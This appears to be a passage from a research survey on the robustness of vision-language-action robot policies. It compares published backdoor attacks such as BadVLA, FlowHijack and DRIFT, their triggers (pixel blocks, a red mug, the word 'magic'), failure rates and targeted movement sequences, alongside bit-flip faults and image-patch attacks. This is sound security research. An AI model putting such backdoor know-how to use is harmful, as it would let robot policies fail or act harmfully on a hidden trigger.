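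The backdoor worked reliably only when retraining covered more than the start of denoising. On the Goal suite, it caused 23.9% of tasks to fail when τ₀ was 0.1, 57.4% at 0.2 and 100% at 0.4 or above. An and colleagues argue that the early velocities set the overall movement and that later steps amplify an initial error. But if amplification were strong, a narrow window should have worked better. The results fit Geens and colleagues' finding that later steps correct most of an early error, so the backdoor has to change enough steps to outweigh that correction.

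A narrow window may also train the network too little, which is how An and colleagues explain the low results. The results also don't prove that the later velocities stay correct when τ₀ is 0.4. Training includes no examples of the right velocity for a triggered picture at later times, so the change could spread to those steps too.

DRIFT succeeded with a loss on the first step alone because its patch stays in the picture and can influence every step.

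### Backdoors in token policies

Li and colleagues tested BadVLA on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-FAST. With either a block of pixels or a red mug as the trigger, each policy's average failure rate was above 98% when the trigger was present. These rates include failures that would have happened without the trigger, which matter most for SpatialVLA on the Long suite. After training with a different backdoor, SpatialVLA completed only 14% to 23% of that suite's episodes without a complete trigger.

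With the pixel trigger, BadVLA worked about as well on π0 as on these token policies. It was much weaker on π0 with the natural triggers, but FlowHijack succeeded with the same triggers on the same policy, so BadVLA's weaker result does not show that flow matching resists backdoors. BadVLA retrains the backbone to separate pictures with and without the trigger, and An and colleagues think it failed because the backbone had learned to ignore small changes such as an upside-down cup. The comparison with token policies is also uneven, because the red mug in their tests was a different kind of trigger from an altered object or a background item.

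The token policies differed more when the attacker wanted a specific result. Li and colleagues trained each policy to carry out a chosen sequence of movements when a particular object was in view and its input included the word "magic". OpenVLA did so in 75% of trials, SpatialVLA in 52% and π0-FAST in 48%. These rates depend on how well each policy learns the new sequence, so a less capable policy can look more secure.

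Backdoor training teaches a policy to produce harmful actions, and both kinds of action head can learn them. Backdoors therefore test error correction less well than bit flips, which disturb a policy that has learned only the correct task.

### What weight faults can predict about altered pictures

A flipped weight and a manipulated image both disturb every denoising step, so an early correction cannot fully remove either disturbance. But they usually enter the policy at different places. In π0, most of the damaging flips were in the last layer of the action expert, whereas a manipulated image first changes the encoder's features. Zhao and colleagues' experiment is closer to an image attack because it corrupts those features before they reach the head. In that experiment, the denoising policy failed about as often as the regression policy.

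π0.5 was harder to break than π0 in both kinds of test. It needed more flips, and Tae and Lee needed a larger patch to make it fail. But Gao and colleagues found that a typical flip moved π0.5's action more than π0's, so stronger damping is an unlikely explanation for its larger flip budget.

OpenVLA-OFT is the clearest evidence that the number of bit flips needed to break a policy is a poor guide to how well it withstands image attacks. One flip was enough to make it fail, while OpenVLA needed more on most suites. Yet it did much better than OpenVLA under image attacks. In Xu and colleagues' patch tests, it kept about a third of its clean success rate, while OpenVLA's fell to zero.
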